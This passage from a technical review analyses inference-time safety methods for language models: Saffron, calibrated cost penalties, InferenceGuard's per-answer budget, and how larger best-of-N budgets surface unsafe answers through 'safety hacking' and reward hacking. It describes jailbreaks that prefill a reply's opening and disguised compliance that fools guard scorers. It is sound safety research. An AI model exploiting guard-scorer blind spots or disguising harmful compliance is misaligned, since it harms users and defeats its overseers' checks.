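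Each of these thresholds is the compute at which ASR would reach zero if its trend continued. Qiu and colleagues say that ASR falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A line through the two beam search results reaches an ASR of zero at about 3,800 TFLOP. For any such line, ScalEff falls as compute rises if the limit is below the zero point, and rises if the limit is above it. The published conclusion therefore depends as much on the choice of limit as on the search.

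ScalEff can also be high for a model with no defense. An undefended model that used 1 TFLOP and had an ASR of 0.897 would get a ScalEff of 6.9 with the 500-TFLOP limit, almost four times the best published value for beam search.

The comparison also rests on little data. All four ASRs are multiples of 1/32, so the test evidently used 32 prompts. With MCTS, the attack succeeded on 29 prompts without lookahead and 28 with it, a difference of one prompt. With beam search, it succeeded on 25 without lookahead and 18 with it, a bigger difference but still only seven prompts.

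Extra scorer calls may not explain the whole rise in compute, either. If the beam width stays the same, doubling the number of children should roughly double the scorer's work and leave the policy model's unchanged, so total compute should at most about double. It rose 2.6-fold, so something else must have grown too, perhaps the beam width or the amount of text the models had to reprocess.

The basic finding doesn't depend on ScalEff. Beam search with four children still had an ASR of 0.562 after using 320 TFLOP, while best-of-N reached about 0.4 with 190 TFLOP. The equal-compute results on the larger prompt sets show the same order. These results support the claim that the two tree searches, as Qiu and colleagues ran them, did worse than best-of-N under this attack, but they don't establish that exploring more candidates is wasteful in general.

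### An unnamed judge

Qiu and colleagues say that ASR is typically measured with a separate model, but they don't name the model that judged whether attacks succeeded in their own experiments. Their experimental section lists Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer, and the appendix gives the hardware, search settings and training details, but neither identifies the judge. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether the judge was independent of the scorer.

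If Llama Guard 3 1B both guided the selection of answers and judged them, the ASR would leave out any harmful answer that it wrongly accepted, the same problem as in ThinkSafe's tests. The ranking of the methods could still hold, since they all relied on the same guard. Best-of-N would have a slight advantage, because it would select by exactly the score that the judge used, while Saffron selects by an approximation. But Saffron can reach unusual text that sampling would almost never produce, so it has more chances to find harmful answers that Llama Guard accepts. An independent judge would catch some of those answers.

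Other researchers have named their judges. *AURA* (2025) used GPT-4o to measure the attack success rate of a search guided by a safety process reward model (PRM). It tested the search with 2, 4 and 8 sampled responses and found that safety improved consistently as the number rose. The judge was a different model from the PRM that scored the responses, but the two were not completely separate, because GPT-4o also synthesised data for the project.

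A judge can recognise a plain refusal within the 32-token limit, which is about two dozen words. But no judge can detect from so little text that an answer opens with a moral objection and then complies, like the deepfake example from Zhang and colleagues. Saffron's search looks for text that scores well at every step up to the cut-off, so it would probably find such openings if Llama Guard rates them highly. Having the policy model continue the selected openings for a few hundred more tokens would show how many stay safe.

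### Output quality

The evidence on quality consists of six examples, all responses to harmful prompts. Qiu and colleagues compare Saffron at a width of 32 with DeepAlign, a training method designed to resist the same attack. DeepAlign's refusals are repetitive, and 77% begin with the same sentence. Saffron's vary more, and some offer help. For example, the selected answer to a question about suicide declines to give a method and suggests contacting a doctor or a crisis hotline.

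These examples show that Saffron can produce readable refusals, but six selected responses don't show how often it does. Comparing the safety of Saffron and DeepAlign would have been more useful, but the tables of attack results omit DeepAlign. DeepAlign needs no search or other extra computation at generation time, so if it also stops more attacks than Saffron, most developers would accept some repetitive refusals.

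None of the experiments used harmless prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal or damage to ordinary answers. Both are possible because the search maximises a safety score at every token and gives no weight to usefulness. On a recipe request, many candidate tokens would be equally safe, and small errors in the MRM would determine which one was chosen. Qiu and colleagues required Saffron to write at least 16 new tokens, presumably to stop it from ending an answer early while the score was high.

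### Where an MRM can be used

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and an MRM works only with the tokenizer it was built for. Each entry in the MRM's output stands for one particular token, and another model family may lack that token or number it differently. Llama 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 1B share a tokenizer, which made the experiment straightforward. A developer with a policy model that uses a different tokenizer would have to score a new dataset and train a new MRM. An ordinary guard model reads text, so it can score answers from any policy model.

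This is a minor difficulty for a large developer, because the MRM has only a billion parameters, most of them frozen during training, and an existing guard can provide the scores.

Qiu and colleagues also restrict the method to closed models, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the search off. The provider of a hosted model controls the search, but usually also decides whether users may write the opening of the model's reply. A provider that doesn't allow this already blocks the attack used in these tests. Saffron may help against jailbreaks that rely on the prompt alone, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test any.

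### Later versions and follow-up work

Saffron later appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop under a new title, *Efficient Inference Scaling for Safety Assurance*. The new abstract makes the same claims as the original and mentions no new experiments. The original had already announced the release of the model and Safety4M, and Qiu and colleagues' project page lists both as available. The workshop abstract says they will be released once the paper is accepted, probably because that version went through anonymous review.

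With a public MRM, the missing tests would take fairly little compute. The most important are a comparison with one-by-one scoring and a second evaluation with a named judge. No independent group seems to have published either by October 2026. Later work has adopted the broader idea of efficient token-level scoring, though not necessarily from Saffron. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) credits FaRMA with substantially reducing the compute needed for reward-guided generation.

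## Selecting for helpfulness under a safety constraint

Saffron picks tokens by their safety score alone, which favours refusals even on harmless questions. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present a search method called InferenceGuard in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. In a post about the paper, they point out that a model can easily reach a high safety rate by not answering.

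Many systems look for the most helpful answer that is safe enough. They need a scorer for helpfulness, a scorer for safety, and a rule for combining the two scores. STAIR combined them in its training reward, but a system can also apply such a rule to candidates at generation time.

Suppose the policy model has written four answers to the question about removing limescale from a kettle. The scores are invented, and cost is one minus the safety score.

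| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal: "I can't help with that" | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Descaler: buy one and follow the packet | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Vinegar: boil it with the lid open | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bleach: pour in vinegar, then add bleach | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Choosing by safety alone returns the refusal. Choosing by helpfulness alone returns the bleach answer, which promises the cleanest kettle and produces chlorine gas.

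### A hard filter

The simplest rule discards every answer whose safety score is below a threshold and returns the most helpful of the rest. If none remain, the system abstains, typically with a stock refusal. The rule returns the vinegar answer at a threshold of 0.70 and the descaler answer at 0.90. At 0.98 only the refusal is left, so a very strict filter gives the same result as choosing by safety alone.

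The filter ignores score differences between answers that pass, which is useful because small gaps in a guard model's scores may reflect only phrasing. The drawback is the abrupt cutoff. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter keeps an answer that scores 0.71 and rejects one that scores 0.69, although the guard model's scores barely distinguish them.

When a request is harmful, a good filter leaves only refusals and safe partial answers. The helpfulness scorer can then select a refusal that explains the danger or suggests a legitimate alternative. It has to compare refusals with detailed harmful instructions only if the filter wrongly passes those instructions, which becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

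Drawing more answers also makes abstention rarer. If each answer passes with probability w, independently of the others, the system abstains with probability (1 − w)^N. Suppose a guard wrongly rejects 40% of the good answers to a harmless question. A system that wrote one answer would refuse 40% of the time, and one that wrote eight would refuse 0.07% of the time. This works only if the guard's errors are independent, and a guard that reacts to an alarming word in the prompt may reject all eight answers.

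### A penalty for predicted cost

Instead of discarding answers, a system can subtract a multiple of the predicted cost c from the helpfulness score r:

r_λ = r − λc

The multiplier λ is how many points of helpfulness the system will give up to avoid one point of cost. In the kettle example, the bleach answer wins when λ is below 0.13, the vinegar answer between 0.13 and 0.67, the descaler answer between 0.67 and 17.5, and the refusal above 17.5.

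Under this rule, enough helpfulness can outweigh any danger. If the helpfulness scorer gave the bleach answer 2.0 instead of 0.95, that answer would win at λ = 1 with a total of 1.05, compared with 0.70 for the descaler answer. A hard filter would still discard the bleach answer.

Developers usually set λ by hand. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues calculate it from a limit on average cost. They start from the objective of Safe RLHF, an earlier method for training a policy model with separate reward and cost models:

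maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π₀ is the original model's distribution over answers, and π is the new one. E denotes an average over prompts and answers. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the original model, and τ is the cost limit.

For a fixed λ, the solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Raising λ moves probability towards lower-cost answers, so the average cost never rises. This makes the right λ easy to find by binary search, which raises λ when the average cost is above τ and lowers it when the average cost is below τ. If the average cost is within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

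Suppose the four kettle answers are equally likely, β is 0.2 and the limit on average cost is 0.10. The average cost is 0.55 at λ = 0, 0.127 at λ = 1 and 0.088 at λ = 2. At λ = 1.5 it is 0.102, slightly over the limit, and the search converges near 1.55. At that value, the descaler answer has the highest combined score.

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. The search for λ only reweights these answers, so it doesn't require generating new ones. To be cautious, they repeated the calibration on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values of λ. They intend this to protect against differences between the calibration prompts and real ones, but resampling captures only random variation within the calibration set, not the effect of real users sending more dangerous prompts.

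They also prove a bound on the error in λ that shrinks as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but its constants make it useless at realistic sizes. Even if r and c stay between −1 and 1, λ is at most 2, and β is 1, the bound would require more than six billion answers per prompt. The measurements are better evidence that the calibration works. The table gives results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B.

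| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The average cost stayed below every achievable limit, usually by about 0.13. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 made the multiplier ten times as large, because few of the model's sampled answers had a lower cost. No multiplier was large enough to meet a limit of −5.00.

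The calibration is exact for the reweighted distribution, which best-of-N only approximates because it always takes the top answer. In the kettle example, the reweighted distribution has an average cost of 0.10, while best-of-N would pick the descaler answer, which has a cost of 0.05. Chittepu and colleagues warn that N should be at least the number of answers per prompt used in calibration, because a smaller N makes the calibrated penalty too harsh.

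The cost model learned from pairwise comparisons, so its scores have no fixed zero point. The cost limits therefore have no meaning outside this experiment and don't correspond to an acceptable amount of harm. The researchers used −4 for Llama because its average cost was already low, and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B because a stricter limit was unsuitable.

### Did the penalty make answers safer?

Chittepu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Two published 7-billion-parameter models scored the answers, one for helpfulness and the other for harm. With the multiplier λ calibrated to 0.6, best-of-20 on Llama balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the policy model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which also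 trains the policy model, did better than all the other methods. Setting λ to zero produced very harmful answers, while raising it to 2 made answers less helpful and little safer.

A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave best-of-20 nearly the same ratings at all three values of the multiplier λ. The researchers suggest that GPT's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings both reflect the overall quality of an answer. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two dedicated models. This explanation is only partly convincing, because GPT's harmlessness ratings did rise with λ when the penalty guided token-level methods. The safety improvement from best-of-20 may have been too small to show up in GPT's ratings. In the calibration sweep, average cost fell only from −3.50 without a penalty to −4.13 with the calibrated one.

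The dedicated judges rated the token-level methods less helpful than the model they started from, but also less harmful. The best of them, CD-Q, predicts the expected future score of every possible next token in one pass, much like Saffron's MRM but with a target that takes later text into account. The calibrated λ is only a reasonable guess for these methods, because an exact rule for choosing the next token would have to average over everything the model might write afterwards.

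### A running budget

InferenceGuard gives each answer a fixed budget of safety cost and deducts from it as the text grows. Ji and colleagues require the total for an answer to satisfy

Σ γ^t·C(s_t, y_t) ≤ d

where C is the safety cost of adding token y_t to the text s_t, d is the budget, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A variable z starts at d and tracks what is left:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − C(s_t, y_t))/γ

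With γ = 1, this is plain subtraction. A lower γ makes late harm count for less. At γ = 0.99, a cost at the hundredth token counts for only 37% of its value. That discount would work badly for a jailbroken answer that opens with responsible advice and complies later.

The method adds the remaining budget, z, to the state, which otherwise contains only the text so far. Ji and colleagues define a task cost that is lower for more helpful answers, and set it to infinity whenever z is zero or below. An ordinary search for the lowest cost then stays within the budget without a separate constraint or a multiplier to tune.

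The table splits the kettle answers into two steps, with a budget of 0.25 and no discount. The refusal has only one step.

| Answer | Cost of first step | Left | Cost of second step | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.24 | | |
| Descaler | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Vinegar | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Bleach | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.70 |

The vinegar answer is selected because it is the most helpful one within the safety limit. For finished answers, this amounts to filtering out any whose total harm score exceeds the limit. The limit becomes useful during generation, because a search can drop the bleach answer as soon as its accumulated score exceeds the limit.

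A limit on the total cost is equivalent to a limit at every step only if costs are never negative. Learned cost models don't automatically satisfy this assumption, which Ji and colleagues call natural. The Llama experiment, for example, had negative average costs. When costs can be negative, a limit at every step would reject some answers whose running total exceeded the limit early but ended within it.

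### The critic and the search

After the first step, the vinegar and bleach answers are identical and have the same budget left. InferenceGuard uses a critic, a small network that predicts how the answer will end, to judge whether this opening is worth continuing. The critic takes the policy model's internal state and z as input, rather than the text.

The critic predicts the final task cost and the probability that some budget will remain at the end. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled answers to each training prompt, using squared error for the cost and cross-entropy for the probability. Keeping the outputs separate lets a developer change the penalty for exceeding the budget without retraining.

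The search ranks an unfinished answer by its predicted task cost if the critic's first output is above 0.5, and otherwise gives it a large penalty. If the policy model goes on to add bleach in half of the answers that open with vinegar, a perfect critic returns exactly 0.5, and the search penalises the opening. It then chooses the descaler answer, although the vinegar answer without bleach would have been within budget. If bleach follows only 40% of the time, the search keeps the opening and can reject the bleach when it appears.

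In the experiments, each round extended the surviving answers by blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens, and kept the best quarter of the candidates. If no candidate looked safe, the system sampled again and blocked the tokens it had already tried at each position, to force different text. A system without a critic may use z directly if it can score partial answers for cost.

Searching block by block matters to how well the budget works. Ji and colleagues also added the budget to two methods that choose one token at a time and found it ineffective. In these methods, z has no effect on which token is chosen until the budget runs out, and by then there is no other branch to return to.

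### What "almost surely safe" means

The paper's main safety theorem covers the problem in which exceeding the budget has infinite cost. If the best policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. This follows because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

A companion theorem justifies letting the critic read internal states. It shows that solving the Bellman equation over the model's internal state and z gives a policy that is also optimal for the text itself. In this equation, a state's value is the lowest achievable sum of the current cost and the discounted value of the next state. The theorem assumes that the internal state determines costs and next states exactly as the text does, which is plausible because the model stores results for every token so far.

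None of this guarantees that the running system finds the best policy. The theorem allows a policy that always writes a harmless stock sentence, but the search can use only text that the policy model samples. The critic can also be wrong, and in practice the penalty is large but finite. A penalty of 1,000 adds only 1 to the average cost of a policy that exceeds the budget once in a thousand answers. After the last retry, the published algorithm continues with whatever candidates it has, even if they all look unsafe, although abstaining would be safer.

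The theorem also doesn't establish that the cost function is right. Suppose the cost model misses the danger of mixing vinegar and bleach and assigns the bleach step a cost of 0.10 instead of 0.90. The bleach answer then finishes with 0.10 of its budget left, and it has the highest helpfulness of the four. A perfect search would return it every time and be "almost surely safe" in the theorem's sense.

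### InferenceGuard's measured safety

Ji and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test examples, using a cost budget of 10. The safety rate, the share of answers whose total cost stayed within that budget, was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had some. The results appear in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026).

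With Alpaca, about one answer in eleven exceeded the budget, so the system did not achieve the theorem's probability of one. The 100% for Beaver is also a measured rate, and if the test used all 3,400 examples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.09%.

The baselines were best-of-N, beam search, the token-level method ARGS, and RE-Control, which adjusts the model's internal state during generation. Each used a penalty for safety cost, and best-of-N and beam search also had versions with the budget rule. InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models, and on Beaver it also had the highest average helpfulness score. The budget versions of best-of-N and beam search came next. ARGS could produce safe answers, but most were extremely short, so its helpfulness scores were very poor. A cumulative budget favors short answers because each extra token can only add to the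 cost.

Two choices in the experiments weaken the comparison with penalties. Ji and colleagues used λ = 5 for all the penalty baselines, rather than calibrating it for each model or method as Chittepu and colleagues do. InferenceGuard also used up to 512 candidates, while beam search had at most 256. Part of InferenceGuard's lead could come from the larger search, though best-of-N had up to 500 complete answers and still did worse.

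The biggest weakness is that the same cost model trained the critic, guided the search and determined which answers counted as safe. The safety rates therefore measure how often the search found an answer that this cost model scored as safe. The helpfulness scores likewise came from the reward model that guided the search. For Beaver, the overlap is greater because the same project produced both Beaver and the cost model. An independent judge or human raters could have found harmful answers even where the reported safety rate was 100%.

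The tests also excluded jailbreaks, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees would cover such attacks. The argument about infinite costs applies in principle to any prompt, but in practice the guarantees depend on whether the cost model still recognises harm that an attacker has disguised.

### A limit on the average or on every answer

A limit on average cost allows a few very unsafe answers if the rest have low enough costs. Suppose a system gives 95 users the descaler answer, at a cost of 0.05, and five users the bleach answer, at 0.95. The average is 0.095, within the limit of 0.10. A limit of 0.25 on each answer would rule out the bleach answer, but it would let the system give every user the vinegar answer, which would raise the average cost to 0.20.

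Fixed penalties showed the same difference in the InferenceGuard tests. Some penalty baselines had reasonable average costs, but all of them produced answers that exceeded the budget. They also reduced helpfulness when answers were already safe. In the kettle example, a penalty with λ = 1 ranks the descaler answer above the vinegar answer, even if both have costs well within the acceptable limit.

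Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling average harm can miss rare, severe failures. They cite training methods that use stricter constraints, such as requiring high confidence that the policy meets its safety limit. Their calibration also depends on the mix of prompts. An attacker who sends only harmful requests can get harmful answers while the average harm across all users stays low.

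For dangerous instructions, a limit on every answer is therefore the better choice. A limit on the average suits problems that are each minor but add up across users, such as a slightly rude tone. But a per-answer limit can be impossible to meet for some prompts, so the system needs a way to abstain. Otherwise it has to return an answer that breaks the limit, as InferenceGuard did for roughly 9% of the Alpaca prompts.

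## Why larger sample budgets can select unsafe answers

A safety limit on every answer can fail because guard models wrongly accept some unsafe answers, and drawing more answers increases the number of these errors. The hard-filter pipeline returns the most helpful accepted answer, so an accepted unsafe answer reaches the user if it scores higher on helpfulness than every accepted safe answer.

### Contamination

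Suppose that under a jailbreak 90% of the policy model's answers are unsafe, and that a filter accepts 10% of unsafe answers and 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 unsafe ones and 95 safe ones, so about 49% of the accepted answers are unsafe. With 10,000 answers, both counts are ten times as large and the unsafe share is still about 49%. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls this contamination.

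Contamination depends on the prompt as well as the filter. If half the answers are unsafe, the same filter leaves a contamination of about 10%, and if 99% are unsafe, it leaves 91%. The filter therefore does worst on prompts where the policy model's safety training has failed. A stricter filter can help a lot. For example, one that accepted 1% of unsafe answers and only 80% of safe ones would cut the 49% contamination to about 10%.

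More draws make abstention rarer. In the first example, a single answer passes the filter 18.5% of the time, so a system with one draw usually abstains and returns an unsafe answer on only 9% of attempts. If it picks at random among the accepted answers, the rate of unsafe answers rises to 39% with eight draws and 49% with 32. Abstaining was a safe outcome on this prompt, although fewer abstentions would be welcome on a harmless question.

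In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit in programming. They had models write many solutions to each problem, accepted those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and then ran a much more thorough set of tests on the accepted solutions. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed these tests more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because their accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

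Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when accepting a wrong solution carries a penalty. It was often below ten, even with free computation, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. For weak models and high penalties, the best number was zero. These results are for code, but a jailbroken model is similar to a weak coding model, since most of the answers that reach the filter are bad.

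### Amplification

Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as the selection of an answer that passes the learned safety filter but is unsafe. Abstaining doesn't count as safety hacking. The term doesn't imply an attacker or any intent to deceive, because ordinary sampling and ranking are enough to produce it.

In the kettle example, the bleach answer had the highest helpfulness score, 0.95, and no safe answer scored above 0.85. Suppose the guard wrongly accepts the bleach answer and the policy model writes it in 1% of draws. Best-of-N then returns it whenever it comes up, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 8% for 8 draws, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A random choice among accepted answers would return it about 1% of the time, however many answers the system drew. Wachi and colleagues use the term "amplification" for this increase caused by ranking.

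Their general result compares two groups of accepted answers. Let S(t) be the chance that a single draw is accepted, safe and has a reward above t, and let U(t) be the same chance for an unsafe answer. For any reward levels t and s,

(1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N ≤ P(safety hacking) ≤ 1 − (1 − U(s))^N + (1 − U(s) − S(s))^N

The left side is the chance that at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe one does, in which case the system must return an unsafe answer. The right side is one minus the chance that at least one safe accepted answer scores above s and no unsafe one does. In the bleach example, t is 0.85, so S(t) is 0 and U(t) is 0.01.

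The bounds depend on each group's upper tail, which is how common very high rewards are in that group. If the unsafe group has the heavier tail, its best answer eventually scores higher than the safe group's best as N grows, even if unsafe answers are much rarer. More precisely, the probability of safety hacking approaches one if there is a reward threshold, which may rise with N, such that the expected number of safe accepted answers above it goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe accepted answers above it grows without limit.

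A larger sample budget can make an unsafe answer more likely even when the filter and reward model are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with an unsafe answer of probability ε, in which the typical errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink in proportion to √ε. About log(1/δ)/ε draws are still enough to make the chance of failure at least 1 − δ. If ε is 0.001, 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of returning the unsafe answer. But few systems would draw 3,000 answers to one prompt, and with eight draws the risk would be only 0.8%. The asymptotic result is most worrying when wrongly accepted answers are fairly common.

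A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows how the tails produce this effect. Each draw had a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being unsafe and accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on unsafe ones. The unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. With 8,192 draws, about 3,200 accepted answers are safe, and the best of them scores around 1.5. About 82 are unsafe, and each has nearly a 10% chance of scoring higher than that. By the same reasoning, an unsafe answer would be returned roughly one time in seven with 100 draws. When both groups had the same spread of errors, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 draws.

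### Safety hacking with real models

The main experiment used 714 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each, and Llama Guard 3 8B accepted an answer if its safety score was at least 0.95. The Beaver reward model then ranked the accepted answers. A separate model, the HarmBench classifier, judged whether the returned answer was unsafe. Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma. The percentages in the table cover only cases where the system returned an answer.

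| Filter and reward model | N | Unsafe answer returned | No safe answer accepted | Unsafe answer outranked safe ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

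The last two columns add up to the total, apart from rounding. An unsafe answer can win because the filter accepted no safe answer, or because the unsafe answer outranked the safe ones. With a single draw there is nothing to outrank, so every failure is a "no safe answer accepted" failure. These failures became rare as the number of draws grew, which is the intended benefit of sampling more. With Beaver, however, ranking failures rose by more than these failures fell, so total failures increased.

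Skywork ranked the same filtered answers, and its failure rate at 256 draws was half of Beaver's. Larger budgets therefore don't always make a filtered system less safe. Beaver is the helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project, so it may give high scores to detailed help with a harmful request. Skywork is a general preference model and may have learned to favour refusals of such requests. Wachi and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but they found that among accepted answers, the unsafe ones had the heavier upper tail of scores under Beaver, while the safe ones did under Skywork.

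After 256 draws, the ShieldGemma filter had accepted both safe and unsafe answers for about 39% of the prompts, and Beaver ranked an unsafe one first for 35% of those. The unsafe share of returned answers rose by only 2.7 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points on the two rates, so this is weaker evidence of an increase than the main result. However, the system also abstained less often, in 1.3% of cases, down from 14.2%. If abstentions count as safe, unsafe answers rose from roughly 10% of all cases to 15%.

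The experiment counts an answer as safety hacking whenever Llama Guard accepts it and the HarmBench classifier labels it unsafe, but sometimes Llama Guard will have been right. If Beaver gives higher scores to long, detailed answers and the classifier tends to mislabel those as unsafe, part of the measured increase in safety hacking comes from classifier errors. As a partial check, GPT-5 mini rated the returned answers for safety and usefulness together. Its ratings fell as the number of draws grew, while Beaver's scores rose.

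### Ranking by the safety score itself

Wachi and colleagues' pipeline filters answers by safety and ranks them by a separate reward, whereas Saffron and ordinary safety best-of-N rank by the safety score itself. With that ranking, more draws should normally make the selected answer safer, as the falling attack success rates in Saffron's tests suggest. The risk comes from unsafe answers that receive the very highest safety scores.

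Suppose 70% of answers to a prompt are plainly unsafe and score low, 29.5% are safe, and 0.5% are disguised unsafe answers that the scorer rates above all the others.

| N | Plainly unsafe answer returned | Disguised unsafe answer returned | Total failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
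| 256 | under 0.1% | 72.3% | 72.3% |

Drawing more samples at first helps the search avoid obvious failures, but beyond some point it mostly turns up answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

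They describe each answer by its percentile u on the scorer's ranking, from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the true reward at that percentile, best-of-N earns on average

∫ r(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

In the example, the true reward is 1 between the 70th and 99.5th percentiles and 0 elsewhere, so the average true reward is 0.995^N − 0.70^N. This peaks at about 12 draws, but the peak differs for every prompt. If 90% of the answers were plainly unsafe instead of 70%, it would be at about 30 draws.

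Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, this average either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. That seems too general. Suppose the safe answers occupy the bottom half of the ranking and a narrow band between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles. The chance of selecting a safe answer then falls from 51% with one draw to 8% with five, rises to 94% with 500, and falls again with more draws. The theorem's conclusion holds when the scorer ranks answers correctly up to some point near the top and incorrectly beyond it, which is probably the usual case. But a developer who sees safety improve up to N = 64 can't assume it will still be improving at 256.

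HedgeTune, a method for finding the peak, needs a set of answers with both the scorer's ratings and true ratings, but only once. For safety, the rare answers at the top of the ranking matter most, and they are easy to miss. In this example, a sample of 200 labelled answers would contain none of the disguised ones 37% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on general answer quality. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward, and 44-million-parameter models were trained to imitate it from up to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as N grew. Models that small are probably easier to exploit than an 8-billion-parameter guard. But a safety experiment could easily miss the same pattern if one guard both ranked and judged the answers.

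### Selecting less greedily

Choosing N well is one way to limit overoptimisation. Another is to stop always taking the top answer. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues study, picks answer i with probability

P(i) = e^(a·r_i) / Σ_j e^(a·r_j)

where r_i is its score. At a = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as a grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Pessimistic sampling comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, who prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size. Their alternative penalises how far selection moves the output from what the policy model would normally write, and they prove that its performance doesn't degrade as N grows. Wachi and colleagues apply it after the safety filter. With m accepted answers, the probability of each is

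P(i) = max(0, (r_i − k)/β) / m

The software sets the cut-off k so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger β makes the selection closer to random.

The table shows both methods applied to the helpfulness scores of the four kettle answers, assuming the filter wrongly accepted the bleach answer and the system drew each answer once.

| Method | Refusal (0.05) | Descaler (0.75) | Vinegar (0.85) | Bleach (0.95) |
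| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pessimistic, β = 1 | 10% | 27.5% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Soft, a = 5 | 0.6% | 18.5% | 30.5% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-N | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both methods return the bleach answer much less often than best-of-N does, but more often than a random choice would, because they still favor high scores and cannot detect that this one is a mistake. If the bleach answer had the lowest score instead, best-of-N would never return it, but pessimistic sampling would return it 10% of the time.

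The Skywork experiment seems to be a case of this. Skywork tended to rank the safe accepted answers first, so taking its top answer worked well. At 256 draws, the safety hacking rate was 8.7% for pessimistic sampling and 6.8% for plain selection. With Beaver, pessimistic sampling was safer because its rate stayed closer to that of random choice as N grew.

Pessimistic sampling does come with a guarantee for every N. If κ is the contamination and R is the range to which the system clips the rewards, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

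κ + √((R/β)·κ(1 − κ))

This bound is loose. In the simulation above, with κ at 2.5%, R at 4 and β at 1, it allows a failure rate of 34%, while the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. It also can't fall below κ, so with a contamination of 49% it would offer no useful protection. The method makes most sense when the filter is good and the developer doesn't know which group the reward model favours. A developer with enough labelled answers to find out could choose a better reward model instead.

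### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that pessimistic sampling is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. They lower the scores of individual answers instead. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the policy model. It does this badly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and returns the answer with the highest adjusted reward.

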